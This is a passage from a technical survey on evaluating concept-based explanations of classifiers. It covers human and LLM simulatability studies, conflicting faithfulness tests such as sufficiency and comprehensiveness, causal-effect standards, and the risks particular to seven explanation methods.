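The study used only photographs for which the formula gives the model's answer when all the concepts are marked correctly. A perfect observer would have scored 100%, but people scored about a third lower because they misjudged concepts. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between participants, so concepts had no clear advantage over examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts. They base this limit on how well people recognized concepts and on people's stated preferences, since predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8.

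Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used 16 concepts to approximate a classifier of 16 kinds of scene. The average distance between the approximation's output and the classifier's was 1.26 when concept scores could be any number, 2.54 when they were probabilities and 2.95 when they were yes or no. Some of the advantage of unrestricted scores may come from leakage.

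Studies with people are expensive, so ConSim uses an LLM instead of people to predict the classifier's outputs. Poché and colleagues give the LLM explanations only before it starts predicting, because an explanation of a new text would reveal the classifier's output. The score is the share of correct predictions. Using an LLM let them test 24,560 settings for about seven dollars. Non-negative matrix factorisation performed best overall.

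The LLM may hardly need the explanation. In a replication by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), LLMs given only the task and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. To score 0.7, an LLM must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

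Good and bad explanations could therefore receive the same score. In one test with medical professions, two methods scored 0.712, although one described "dentist" through dentistry and teeth and the other linked it to words such as "scholarship" and "professor".

ConSim originally replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to keep the LLM from classifying the texts itself. The replication showed that this safeguard fails when a trivial explanation simply names the predicted class. From that explanation, the LLM can learn that Class_1 means "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself. The trivial explanation outperformed every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including it as a baseline, testing several LLMs and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. Explanations helped somewhat, most clearly on a dataset with easily confused emotions. More capable LLMs will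 probably make the problem worse, because they can solve more tasks without help.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Tests meant to measure faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares tests for explanations that select or score words. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the selected words are kept, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are deleted, and a large drop is good.

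Take the review "Great, not slow" and these invented probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Great, not slow | 0.9 |
| Great | 0.8 |
| Not | 0.5 |
| Not slow | 0.7 |
| Great, slow | 0.4 |

If the explanation is "great", the sufficiency drop is 0.1 and the comprehensiveness drop is 0.2. If it is "not", the drops are 0.4 and 0.5. The two tests favour different words, but not because of a measurement error. Sufficiency favours "great" because the model's score falls less when only that word is kept, while comprehensiveness favours "not" because the score falls more when that word is removed.

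Shanklin and colleagues write such tests in a common form:

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(x, x′) ], with x′ drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original x. The rule ℓ scores how well the model's response fits the explanation, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging. On one view, the general idea of faithfulness, an accurate account of the model's behaviour, leaves all three choices open. Different tests make different choices, which people have to justify by what the explanation claims and what it is for. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The purpose of giving these reasons supports some choices in a test of faithfulness but does not settle them all.

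This argument is about words, but it also applies to concepts. S-Learner was better than Approx by L2 error but worse by norm difference, so which one is better depends on the choice of ℓ. Order-faithfulness uses the ranking of effects instead of their sizes. Kůr and colleagues' completeness bounds apply to the comparison between the model and its reconstruction from concepts.

### Causal effects as the standard

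The main argument for judging explanations by causal effects is that people read them as causal claims. Someone who learns that food mattered to a prediction will expect that the prediction would have been different if the food had been different. Running the explained model on counterfactual inputs tests that expectation directly. Checking whether an explanation agrees with the model on existing inputs is a weaker test, because if good food and good decor always occurred together, an explanation based on either one could fit equally well.

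Ramaswamy and colleagues found signs that an explanation can credit concepts the network did not use. One method explained a scene classifier's "bathroom" class through toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a linear classifier using a network's features recognised each of these less well than it recognised bathrooms. It is therefore doubtful that the scene classifier recognised bathrooms by first recognising toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept to capture its causal role.

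One reply is that the causal standard leaves the same choices open. Gender had a direct effect of zero and a total effect of −0.10 in the invented hiring model, and the ranking of methods changed between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Another is that testing one concept at a time can miss a correct explanation. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever the food or the decor is good. For a review that praises both, changing either one alone has no effect, although the two concepts together fully account for the answer.

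These replies are reasons to state the causal claim more precisely, but they do not justify going back to correlation. Changing food and decor together would reveal their joint effect, which is also causal. Others can test an explanation if it specifies the concept change, the concepts held fixed and the inputs covered. A probe is enough if the claim is only that a network contains information about a concept.

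### Risks that come with each requirement

The requirements in Abraham and colleagues' comparison of seven methods each bring a particular risk:

| Requirement or omission | Methods | Risk | Property at risk | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels at test time | CONEXP, S-Learner, Approx | A labelling error makes the method estimate a different change | Faithfulness | Have people label a sample |
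| Weights, and examples of the concept | TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP | The concept direction depends on the examples or tracks another concept | Stability, correct meaning | Repeat with a second dataset |
| Control of training | CausaLM | The estimate partly describes a second network | Faithfulness | Compare the networks' ordinary predictions |
| An altered representation | INLP, CausaLM | Later layers receive values that no real input would produce | Faithfulness | Compare with a few edited inputs |
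| No confounder control | CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP | A correlated concept gets the credit | Faithfulness | Change one concept at a time |

Concept bottleneck models also require control of training, but their typical risk is leakage, which can change what the concept scores mean. The main risk with LLM-generated counterfactuals is that the rewrite changes something other than the intended concept. Usefulness does not depend on any of these requirements. Any of the methods can produce an explanation with too many concepts for a person to use, and only a test with the intended readers would show this.
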